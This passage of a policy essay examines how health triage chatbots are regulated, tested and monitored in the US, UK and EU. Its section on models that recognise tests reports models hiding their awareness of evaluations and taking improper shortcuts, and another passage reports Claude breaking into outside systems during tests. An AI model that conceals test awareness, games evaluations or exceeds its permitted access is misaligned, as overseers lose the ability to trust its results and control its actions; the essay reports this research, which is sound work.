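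Makers can't yet use the axes to work out what they must do. Covington notes that the paper does not explain which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. Two makers of similar triage tools could place them at different points on the grid and have no way to know which placement was right.

### Examining software like a doctor

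The FDA is considering an approach to pre-launch evidence based on how doctors qualify. Nobody can test a chatbot on every message it might receive, just as an examiner can't test a doctor on every patient they might meet. The FDA would test a sample of abilities, then check whether good results carry over to clinical use.

The paper proposes ten areas for testing, and a maker would use those relevant to its product. They include recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, expressing uncertainty and giving stable answers when a patient rewords the same problem. The tests also cover different age groups, dialects and levels of literacy. Several of these areas match known faults. The models in CARE-Bench seldom asked for missing information, and software that recognises "tight chest" but not "bit chesty" would fail a good test of rewording.

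The FDA would want results for the finished product as patients will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This is the right test, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that a single long instruction could change how well a model triaged. Under this standard, a product maker could not rely on a model developer's published scores.

The second stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, could take five forms. A maker could test the product on past patients' records, run it on live cases without showing its answers to the staff making the decisions, hire actors to play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the product handles real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA does not think every product needs a prospective study. If a product sends patients home without human review, its maker should have to justify not running one, because tests on old records can't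 show whether patients understand or follow the advice.

The FDA also asks how large such studies should be. A maker that tested ten abilities on 100 cases each would have 1,000 results, but perhaps only 100 would concern emergencies. If the product recognised all 100, it could still miss about 3% of emergencies in use. A pass mark should therefore include a minimum number of independent emergency cases as well as a minimum score.

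### Less proof before launch, more monitoring after

The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product if its maker monitors it closely after launch. The maker could repeat the original tests periodically, ask clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports requiring less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue, and that monitoring would catch failures nobody predicted. The firm would benefit if more companies could afford to enter the market, but its argument about versions is sound, because the model tested may no longer be in use by the time a long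 trial ends.

For triage, though, monitoring can miss dangerous errors because a conversation that wrongly reassures someone looks successful in the record. Innolitics does not address this weakness. If clinicians review 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and 1 in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, they have about a 10% chance of seeing one. The FDA should accept less evidence before launch only if the maker can link its conversations to later hospital and death records.

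The maker also needs to know when the underlying model changes. NEDA had no warning that Cass had added generative AI to Tessa, and a model developer can likewise leave a product maker uninformed. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes. It also suggests that model developers could give the agency confidential files on their models' training and known weaknesses, which product makers could then cite. Submitting the files would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A contract of the kind NEDA lacked would protect a product maker better.

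### Legal objections and comments

The FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to carry out the ideas in it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before launch fit within existing procedures but that those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. If so, the FDA could lower the demands before launch but might not be able to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate for that. Lenz adds that the FDA has allowed for such trade-offs in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

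Another objection to comparing devices with doctors is that, in the United States, the states license doctors while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and expect confusion among regulators. This objection is weaker against testing, because the FDA can require evidence that a device gives safe advice without deciding whether the device is practising medicine. It would be stronger if a passing score came to be treated like a medical licence.

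Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but does not want them to become a new classification system by default (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a product is meant to do.

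The Chamber, which represents businesses, is right about the word "competent". A triage tool that passes tests of empathy, dosing and medical knowledge may still miss a worsening asthma attack, and a buyer told it is "competent" may not check its separate emergency result. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead makers to design tools to fit the boundaries rather than to reduce the risk. Some European makers already have a reason to do this when they declare that a triage tool is not for emergencies.

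The Chamber's objection to treating advice for patients as riskier is weaker. It argues that a tool offering information for a later appointment differs from one recommending an immediate change of medicine. That is true, but triage software may advise a patient not to make an appointment at all, so no clinician would have a chance to correct the advice.

Other comments dealt with responsibility. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, asked for manufacturer accountability and for joint federal and state "sandboxes" where companies could try products under supervision, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). Provider groups also want makers, not doctors, to answer for these products' safety, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

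### Products in use before authorisation

The FDA is already allowing a few companies to offer devices before it authorises them, through a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a payment model for chronic conditions in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. A company can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules while ACCESS participants use its device. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, these may include the requirement for authorisation before sale and the rules on informed consent and ethical review of research.

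To qualify, a device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression or anxiety, and must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. These companies must collect data on how their devices perform, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. The usual rules apply outside ACCESS.

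By August the FDA had chosen four companies for its TEMPO pilot, according to MedTech Dive. Dexcom's product helps people manage their blood sugar, and Cadence's helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medicine. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety and depression by phone, overseen by a clinician. SonderMind's app supports adults already in therapy or taking medication for anxiety or depression. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that Cadence and Limbic both use generative AI. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for these uses.

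None of the four is a general triage tool, so TEMPO does not allow a company to replace a clinic's receptionist with unauthorised AI. But the pilot raises a problem familiar from crisis lines. SonderMind sensibly says that people experiencing suicidality should not use its app, but a user may become suicidal a month after she starts. The app then has to recognise the change and get her to a human, even though she is no longer among its intended users.

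FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) says it is unclear whether the law allows the FDA to let some devices in the pilot skip authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot. A competitor that paid for a full trial would have reason to complain. The pilot at least requires participants to report data, which a company selling the same conversations as a wellness product does not have to do. British proposals for staged authorisation would also let makers start under supervision.

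### Has the FDA authorised generative AI?

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The Congressional Research Service had reached the same conclusion in June. It noted that RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients had received a "breakthrough" designation in March. The designation gives a company more help from the FDA during development, but not permission to sell the product.

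UpDoc's advertising seems to contradict this. The company's app helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and UpDoc calls it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan the patient's doctor has set.

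The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which gives the FDA's reasons for clearing UpDoc, describes a class II device equivalent to an older insulin product and never mentions a language model. The company had to provide software documentation and studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but it did not have to provide a clinical study. A language model is already talking to patients inside an FDA-cleared device, but the FDA does not appear to have authorised one to make the medical decision itself.

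A triage maker might copy this design by letting a language model talk to the patient while fixed rules decide where to send them for care. The rules would be easier to check and would always give the same answer for the same inputs. But those inputs would come from the language model, so a regulator would need to test how the model interprets phrases like "bit chesty" as thoroughly as it tests the rules.

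The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin, without a new application, as long as the dosing logic stays the same. For a triage tool, adding a language would be a much larger change, because the tool would have to recognize a new set of everyday words for chest pain. The maker should have to repeat its emergency tests in that language before launching that version.

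### Who writes the safety case in England

England has two NHS safety standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the maker and covers the product. DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the system and covers local use, which involves conditions a device certificate does not show, such as whether a particular GP practice has a free appointment for an urgent patient. Both the maker and the deploying organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why any remaining risk is acceptable.

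For the man with the tight chest, the maker's hazard log should include the possibility that the software mistakes "chesty" for a cough. The maker might add a question about pressure or tightness, test it, and record how much risk remains. The practice receives this information and adds hazards that the maker can't control, such as having no same-day appointments left by nine or nobody watching the dashboard at lunchtime. It must then arrange cover, limit how it uses the product, or decide not to use it.

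These standards cover more health IT than device law does, so a safety case should also cover failures in GP Triage's booking layer. The standards also make it harder for a maker and a practice to blame each other, because each must write down which hazards it will control.

The main weakness of the two standards is that each organisation judges its own work. Neither standard sets a minimum sensitivity or the number of emergencies to test, and no regulator has to approve the safety case before patients use the system. A small practice may also lack the expertise to challenge what the maker has written. Its clinical safety officer can list a missed heart attack as a hazard but needs the maker's test data to estimate how often one will happen. The NHS could help by reviewing each widely used product once, in detail, so that practices need to assess only local hazards.

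The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to buy, has a separate evidence framework that puts digital products into three tiers. Tier A covers products that help services run, such as booking software. Tier B covers products that give people health information or help them live healthily. Tier C covers products that treat or diagnose patients or guide their care, and these need the strongest evidence. A GP triage tool and an AI therapist would both be in tier C.

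The maker of a tier C product has to supply evidence that it works, including evidence from settings like those where the NHS will use it. The buyer has to check whether that evidence applies to its own patients and plan how to measure performance after launch. The Groves evaluation of Smart Triage would meet only part of this need because it gave no rate of under-triage. The framework is only guidance for buyers, so a practice can still choose a product because it shortens the phone queue.

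### The chatbot that claims no medical purpose

Critics can fairly argue that this system penalises companies for being open about what their products do. A company may need a quality system, clinical evidence, an outside examination and, in England, a safety case if it says its product triages patients, but may need none of these if it offers a general chatbot that answers the same questions.

The rules seem to affect what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies are focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Some of these tools may be useful and safe. But if makers of careful triage products stay out of the market while patients consult general chatbots, the rules could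 leave the public worse protected.

The FDA's discussion paper does not solve this, because its two axes apply only to medical devices. The agency would judge the substance of a device's advice regardless of any disclaimer, but a general chatbot can give the same advice without undergoing that assessment. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

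Defenders of the intended-purpose test reply that regulators need some limit on what counts as a medical device. People also consult search engines, encyclopedias and friends about chest pain. If a product became a medical device whenever someone asked it a medical question, a developer might have to get every update of a general model authorised for every illness. The developer might instead make the chatbot refuse health questions, which would take away help from people who can't easily see a doctor.

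It is also reasonable to demand more of a product with a stated medical purpose, because its maker invites patients and clinicians to rely on it and may win NHS contracts or insurance payments as a result. Patients can see a GP without using ChatGPT, but they can't easily avoid a triage tool that their practice has made the main way to get an appointment.

A disclaimer does not always settle whether a product is a medical device. Regulators can also consider its advertising and, in the United States, its design. A company that named a chatbot after a doctor, advertised it for chest pain and then denied any medical purpose in the small print would be taking a legal risk. The hardest case is a product like ChatGPT Health, which has a health label and handles questions about symptoms, but whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators could test the limits of their existing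 powers on such products before asking for new ones.

These replies justify lighter rules for general chatbots, but not exempting them from testing altogether. Developers know that people ask their chatbots whether to seek urgent care, since OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask about health. Rules could require a developer to test each major version on a large set of independent emergencies and publish how many it missed, without requiring authorisation for each illness. This would cost a large developer little compared with training the model. It would also end the odd situation where a small company must produce evidence about chest pain for its triage tool, but the developer of the model inside that tool need not.

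## Whether developers or outside testers should verify tail safety

Even if a developer had to publish how many emergencies each new model missed, it would still choose the test cases and decide what counted as a miss. It would also have a financial reason to avoid delaying the launch. An outside tester doesn't have that incentive, but it usually has only the access any customer has, and the developer holds the records that would reveal a rare failure.

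### The case for developers

Developers can test a model before the public uses it, repeat one case thousands of times at little cost and retrain the model when they find a fault. An outsider who finds the same fault can only report it. Developers also have the conversation logs. A dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in a researcher's thousand queries, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could give that answer every day.

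Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown how many logs a developer can search, though not in health. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after Claude broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other incidents as serious as the four the company already knew about.

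An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of those four incidents. Preparing records to share with METR, an independent evaluator, led staff to notice that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident.

Developers can also check a test result against real use. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it would replace in ChatGPT, using simulated conversations with difficult users. The new version did significantly worse on self-harm. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with live users, and it released the model to Plus and Pro subscribers while continuing to monitor it.

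The system card gives the live result in one sentence and omits the number of conversations behind it. Suppose harmful replies to suicidal users had doubled, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, OpenAI would have needed about 23,500 conversations with suicidal users on each model. If 0.15% of users have such a conversation in a week, as the company has estimated, it would have needed a week's traffic from about 16 million users per model. OpenAI is large enough to have run an experiment that size, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

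### The case for outsiders

The August release also supports the case for outside testing, because the company that wanted to launch the model decided which of two conflicting results to believe. It may well have decided correctly, but the decision would have been easier to trust if an independent reviewer had seen both results.

Outsiders can also compare companies. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots the same cases under the same rules, so a buyer can see which missed more emergencies. A developer's figures often can't be compared even with its own earlier ones. OpenAI warns readers of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) not to compare the latest scores with those in older system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Publishing test methods also lets others check the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could rerun the ChatGPT Health vignettes only because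 Ramaswamy's team had published them, and they found that the format affected some of the results.

Outside testers have an incentive to report alarming results, which attract more attention than reassuring ones. One news report on Ramaswamy's study was headlined *ChatGPT Health Missed More Than Half of Emergency Cases* (2026), although the emergencies behind that figure involved only two illnesses. The report quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who wants independent evaluation to be "routine, not optional". Routine testing would also reduce the bias toward alarming results, because testers would have to publish every result, not just the dramatic ones.

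### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's best-known health test, HealthBench, contains 5,000 realistic conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Physicians wrote specific scoring criteria for each conversation. A response earns points for the criteria it meets, and the headline score is an average.

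An average like this measures quality reasonably well but tail safety poorly. A reply to the man with the tight chest could earn points for accuracy, clarity and sympathy without telling him to call an ambulance. Scores also vary when a model answers the same question again, and TechRound reports that the worst of 16 answers could score a third below the average.

HealthBench is becoming less able to distinguish between newer models. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the test is "approaching a noise ceiling", where differences between scores mostly reflect chance. On the version called HealthBench Consensus, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 and GPT-6 Astra 95.5. The card's health section gives no rate of under-triage, so a reader can't tell what share of emergencies Astra would miss. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests. HealthBench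 is public, so an outsider could in principle have caught the error.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. At least three physicians judged each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations.

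*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports the first results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians product, compared with 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.7 for physicians writing their own answers. But this compares OpenAI's finished product with its rivals' models. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, about one point above Claude, so nearly all of the lead over Claude came from what OpenAI had built around the model.

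Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had clinicians test 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The other 0.4% is about 28 responses. If OpenAI published those responses with the harm each might have caused, a hospital would learn more about tail safety than it does from the 99.6% figure.

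### Counting conversations about suicide

Only a developer can estimate how many of its users are in crisis. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These estimates are uncertain even when a company has every message. Of 10,000 messages, about five would contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that found 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would catch four or five real cases and raise about ten false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

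OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The October 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so 9% isn't the rate of bad replies in ordinary use. The 9% also depends on who rates the replies, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

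OpenAI estimated that poor responses to suicidal users had fallen by 65% in real use, but it did not give the starting rate. It did much the same in June 2026, when it announced a 71% fall in health responses flagged for possible factual errors. A 65% fall could leave one poor reply in 20 or one in 20,000. The company could easily publish the rate itself, along with the method.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

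Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, had clinicians check part of its logs. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to this. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists could review conversations that the model flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed. In the second half of the sample, a conversation needed three flags out of four to qualify for review.

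The psychologists found no suicidal user who had not received crisis resources. They did find three mentions of self-injury without suicidal intent that had prompted no crisis response. That was 0.38% of the conversations the language model had flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790. With three misses in 790, the true miss rate could still be about 1%.

No psychologist saw the conversations that neither the language model nor the classifier had flagged. The student with the essay could easily have been in one of them. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their failure rate a lower bound.

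The paper also compares Ash with three GPT-5 models on published safety tests, where the company's choice of measure matters. One test has 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5 answered directly 54.4% of the time and Ash 11.3%, and the abstract lists these figures among its rates of "enabling or harmful content". But GPT-5 never directly answered the six most dangerous questions, and much of its total came from questions that clinicians rated very low risk, which it always answered and Ash nearly always avoided. On the five questions one step below the most dangerous, GPT-5 answered directly 33.6% of the time and Ash never did. This comparison still favours Ash, but it is much fairer than comparing the overall rates.

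Ash failed the published tests far more often than it failed users in the audit. Stamatis and colleagues take this as a reason to rely less on fixed tests and more on continuous checks of real use. The gap has other explanations, though. The researchers tested Ash's model without its classifier but audited the finished product, and the tests used prompts meant to be dangerous.

### Who tests from outside

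University teams have produced most of the independent results on triage and suicide. They choose which products to test and when, and nobody has to repeat a study when the model changes. Industry also funds some of this work. Microsoft, for example, paid for the ratings in the 15-chatbot study.

Researchers and campaign groups also publish test sets that anyone can run. Two of the four that Slingshot used contain 30 prompts each, far too few to measure a rare failure. A developer can also train a model on any public test. Outsiders reuse developers' tests too. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, a researcher who works on the medical testing framework MedHELM, welcomed HealthBench and planned to include it in the framework. An outsider who reruns a developer's test can catch mistakes in the scores but accepts the developer's choice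 of cases.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has access that few academics can get. It tests leading systems before and after release, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It has studied more than 30 systems, but the fields named in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* are cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, not triage. AISI is also not a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

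Health-AI assurance bodies are meant to fill this gap. In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has promoted a network of laboratories that would test products for buyers. This would help hospitals that can't afford their own tests. But technology companies would help run the body that sets the standards for their own products, so the laboratories would need separate funding and a duty to publish failures.

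### What an outsider can't learn from a chat window

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account sends a chatbot 500 messages describing heart attacks, and five replies recommend waiting. She has found a fault, but she doesn't know how many real users write such messages or whether those users would call an ambulance anyway.

She also may not know which model replied. OpenAI has said it moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, and its live experiments give different users different versions. It has also built a safeguard, called safety context, that combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations. A new test account has no earlier conversations, so her results may not apply to someone who has been describing low moods for weeks.

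An outside tester can send more messages through a programming interface, but what she tests may be less like the real product. Stamatis and colleagues accessed the GPT-5 models this way, without any of the filters that ChatGPT adds. Sometimes an outsider can't access the product at all, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with ChatGPT Health.

To test for rare failures, an outsider would need the following:

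| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The deployed version, with its name and settings | Tying a result to what patients actually use |
| The product's standing instructions to the model | Working out whether the model or the instructions caused a fault |
| Permission for automated queries | Sending thousands of cases without losing the account |
| De-identified logs | Finding out how often people write the messages that cause failures |
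| Notice of updates | Repeating the tests before or soon after a change |
| Legal protection | Publishing a failure without risking a lawsuit over the terms of use |

Logs are the hardest to share because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a message. An outsider could instead analyze the logs on the developer's computers and take away only counts. Users could also consent in advance, as Ash's did, but those who agree may differ from those who don't.

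Outside testers need the developer to agree not to keep their test cases or train on them. Every case they send to a chatbot goes to the developer's servers, so without that agreement, a confidential set of test emergencies won't stay confidential, and the test becomes easier each time someone uses it.

### The model changes after the test

Ramaswamy's team tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and published in late February, which is very fast for a medical journal. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new model in March and another in May, then updated the May model in June and replaced it in August. Hospital staff who read the study in September would have learned about a model several versions old.

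Developers don't have this delay, which strengthens the case for making them test every version. Outside testers can shorten the delay by preparing cases and scoring rules in advance and automating the tests, but they need to know an update is coming. A week's notice would be enough to run several thousand written cases. If a developer needs to fix a dangerous fault at once, it should be allowed to release the update first and have the tests run afterwards.

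### Models that recognise tests

A pre-launch test also assumes that a model will behave the same way after the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

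Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In earlier AISI testing described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, presented as tentative, in which one added line told Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark. The share of attempts in which the model took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)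 objects that the company did little to estimate whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. Six models working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested had little effect, but telling it the test's purpose improved the results a lot if the stated purpose was right and worsened them a lot if it was wrong.

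None of this work was about triage, and the 96% is not evidence that models fake their triage scores. A model in an alignment evaluation may have something to gain from misbehaving, such as finishing a task by cheating, but it gains nothing by sending home a patient with chest pain.

Recognizing the test could still distort a model's triage results in the way Hsu and Arnesen describe. Few frightened people type 564 words and end by asking how urgently they need help. If a model treats such a message as a test of emergency recognition, it may escalate more readily than it would in ordinary conversation, and the test would then understate under-triage. If it treats the message as a medical exam, it may focus on naming the illness.

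Testers can measure this by presenting the same emergency twice, once as a tidy case and once among everyday requests, as Peart and colleagues did with signs of distress. If a model catches a heart attack in the tidy case but misses it between two questions about dinner, the second result better reflects real use. Running the model silently on real requests avoids most of the problem, but only a deployer can arrange that.

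### Who hires the tester

Independence depends on who chooses the tester, who pays and who can see a bad result. Governments could organise testing in four main ways:

| Design | Who chooses and pays | Nearest existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker tests its own product | Much class I medical software in Britain | Nobody else checks the choice of cases |
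| Hired auditor | The developer hires an outside firm | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The firm wants to be hired again |
| Government testing | The state chooses the cases and pays | AISI, though it has no power to block a release | Skilled staff are scarce, and updates are frequent |
| Licensed verifier | The maker pays a firm that the government has approved | Outside examiners of medical devices in the EU | Makers can look for a lenient examiner |

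Rules on payment can make a large difference to how accurately auditors report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less.

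A health regulator could do the same for triage by charging makers a fee, assigning licensed testers itself and repeating some of their tests. It could also pay for one large, confidential set of test cases. If writing and checking each case takes an hour and a half of doctors' time, 3,000 emergency cases would take 4,500 hours, or two to three years of one doctor's work. That is too much for a small company or a university team to spend on each product, but a modest cost for a national health service that uses the same cases for every supplier.

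### What Illinois SB 315 will audit

Illinois will adopt the hired-auditor design on 1 January 2028. SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require developers of the most capable general models to hire an independent third party for an annual audit if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement, and that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

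According to the technology distributor Carahsoft, the law requires that the auditor have no financial interest in the developer and that a summary and a redacted report be published within 30 days. The developer still selects the auditor, which may hope to be rehired the next year. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

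SB 315 will hardly affect health triage. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, and DLA Piper (2026) says these frameworks address "catastrophic risks". The firm describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as very similar in scope. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, through means such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A fault that wrongly reassured one heart attack patient a week for two years could harm more than 50 people, but each case would be a separate incident.

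The revenue threshold would also leave out most companies that specialise in triage products. Even for a developer the size of OpenAI, such an audit would check whether the company had followed its procedures but wouldn't measure how many emergencies its model missed.

Two parts of the law would still be useful in health. It sets requirements for access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. When developers release a new or substantially modified model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Legislators could apply both duties to tests of emergency recognition without classifying a missed heart attack as a catastrophe.

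### Developers test the model, outsiders test the product

Developers could test the general model while outsiders test the finished product. Developers already do much of their part. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the safeguards it adds in ChatGPT, because it wants the underlying model to be safe on its own. Outsiders would test the product as patients use it, including the instructions, filters and crisis banner. GPT-5.4 and the clinicians' product built on it differed by 11 points, a gap that testing the model alone would miss.

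The division works well when different companies make the model and the product. Suppose an outside tester finds that a GP practice's app files "bit chesty" under coughs. The product maker can add a rule that catches the phrase, and the practice's patients are safer the same day. But if the fault lies in the general model, every other product built on that model still has it. The tester should therefore report it to the model developer as well, and the developer should have to warn its other customers.

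Responsibility for ChatGPT is harder to divide because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. Outside testers would have to test the whole service, with its safeguards on and using accounts with realistic histories, and they would need OpenAI's permission. OpenAI has little reason to allow this while its rivals do not, which is an argument for legally requiring every large developer to allow it.

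Developers should also not be the only ones who read the logs. An outside team could draw a random sample of conversations on the developer's computers, including ones that no automatic filter had flagged, and have clinicians read them. A random sample would have to be enormous to find rare cases, so the team should also read a larger share of the conversations that mention symptoms or distress, then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. The developer would still do most of the searching, and the outside team would estimate how much it had missed.

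## Monitoring and incident reports after launch

A triage tool's log can show what the tool told a patient but not what happened next. A patient wrongly told to rest at home may recover, go to a hospital or die, and the log will be the same in each case. Monitoring after launch, or post-market surveillance, therefore depends on records that the product maker doesn't hold.

### From a wrong answer to a regulator's order

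Suppose the man with the tight chest uses his practice's app, which classifies "bit chesty" as a cough and offers him an appointment in two days. That night an ambulance takes him to hospital with a heart attack.

The app should have logged his words, its questions, his answers, the level of care it recommended and whether he booked the appointment. It should also have logged which versions of the software, the language model and the standing instructions produced the advice. Without the version numbers, an investigator can't tell whether the faulty version is still in use.

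Somebody then has to connect the heart attack with the app. The hospital doctors have little reason to ask what software he used that morning. His GP might check when the discharge letter arrives, or his family might complain. Otherwise, the error will probably come to light only if a reviewer happens to read that conversation.

In Great Britain, device law requires makers to monitor their devices and report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA, which runs an online system for these reports. Staff and patients can also report problems through the Yellow Card scheme, but according to written evidence to the UK Parliament, it wasn't designed with AI devices in mind. An AI error can be harder to spot than a stopped pump, because a patient who doesn't know that software chose his next step in care won't know to report it.

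Once the MHRA knows about a fault, it can demand information, order the maker to correct it, suspend sales or require a recall. A maker can fix software much faster than it can recall pumps, so finding the first case takes longest. ABHI, the trade body for British health technology companies, argues that regulators are used to tangible failures. Software does harm indirectly, through misleading answers or misplaced trust, so ABHI wants regulators to monitor performance data rather than wait for "smoking gun" events.

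### Reporting deadlines in Britain, the EU and the United States

The deadlines are short once a maker knows about an incident:

| | Great Britain and the EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The maker | The maker, and facilities such as hospitals, but not doctors' offices |
| Death | 10 days | 30 days for the maker, 10 working days for a hospital |
| Other serious harm | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unexpected | 30 days for the maker, 10 working days for a hospital |
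| Urgent threat to public health | 2 days | 5 working days |
| No harm yet | Reportable if the event might have led to serious harm | Reportable by the maker if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm |

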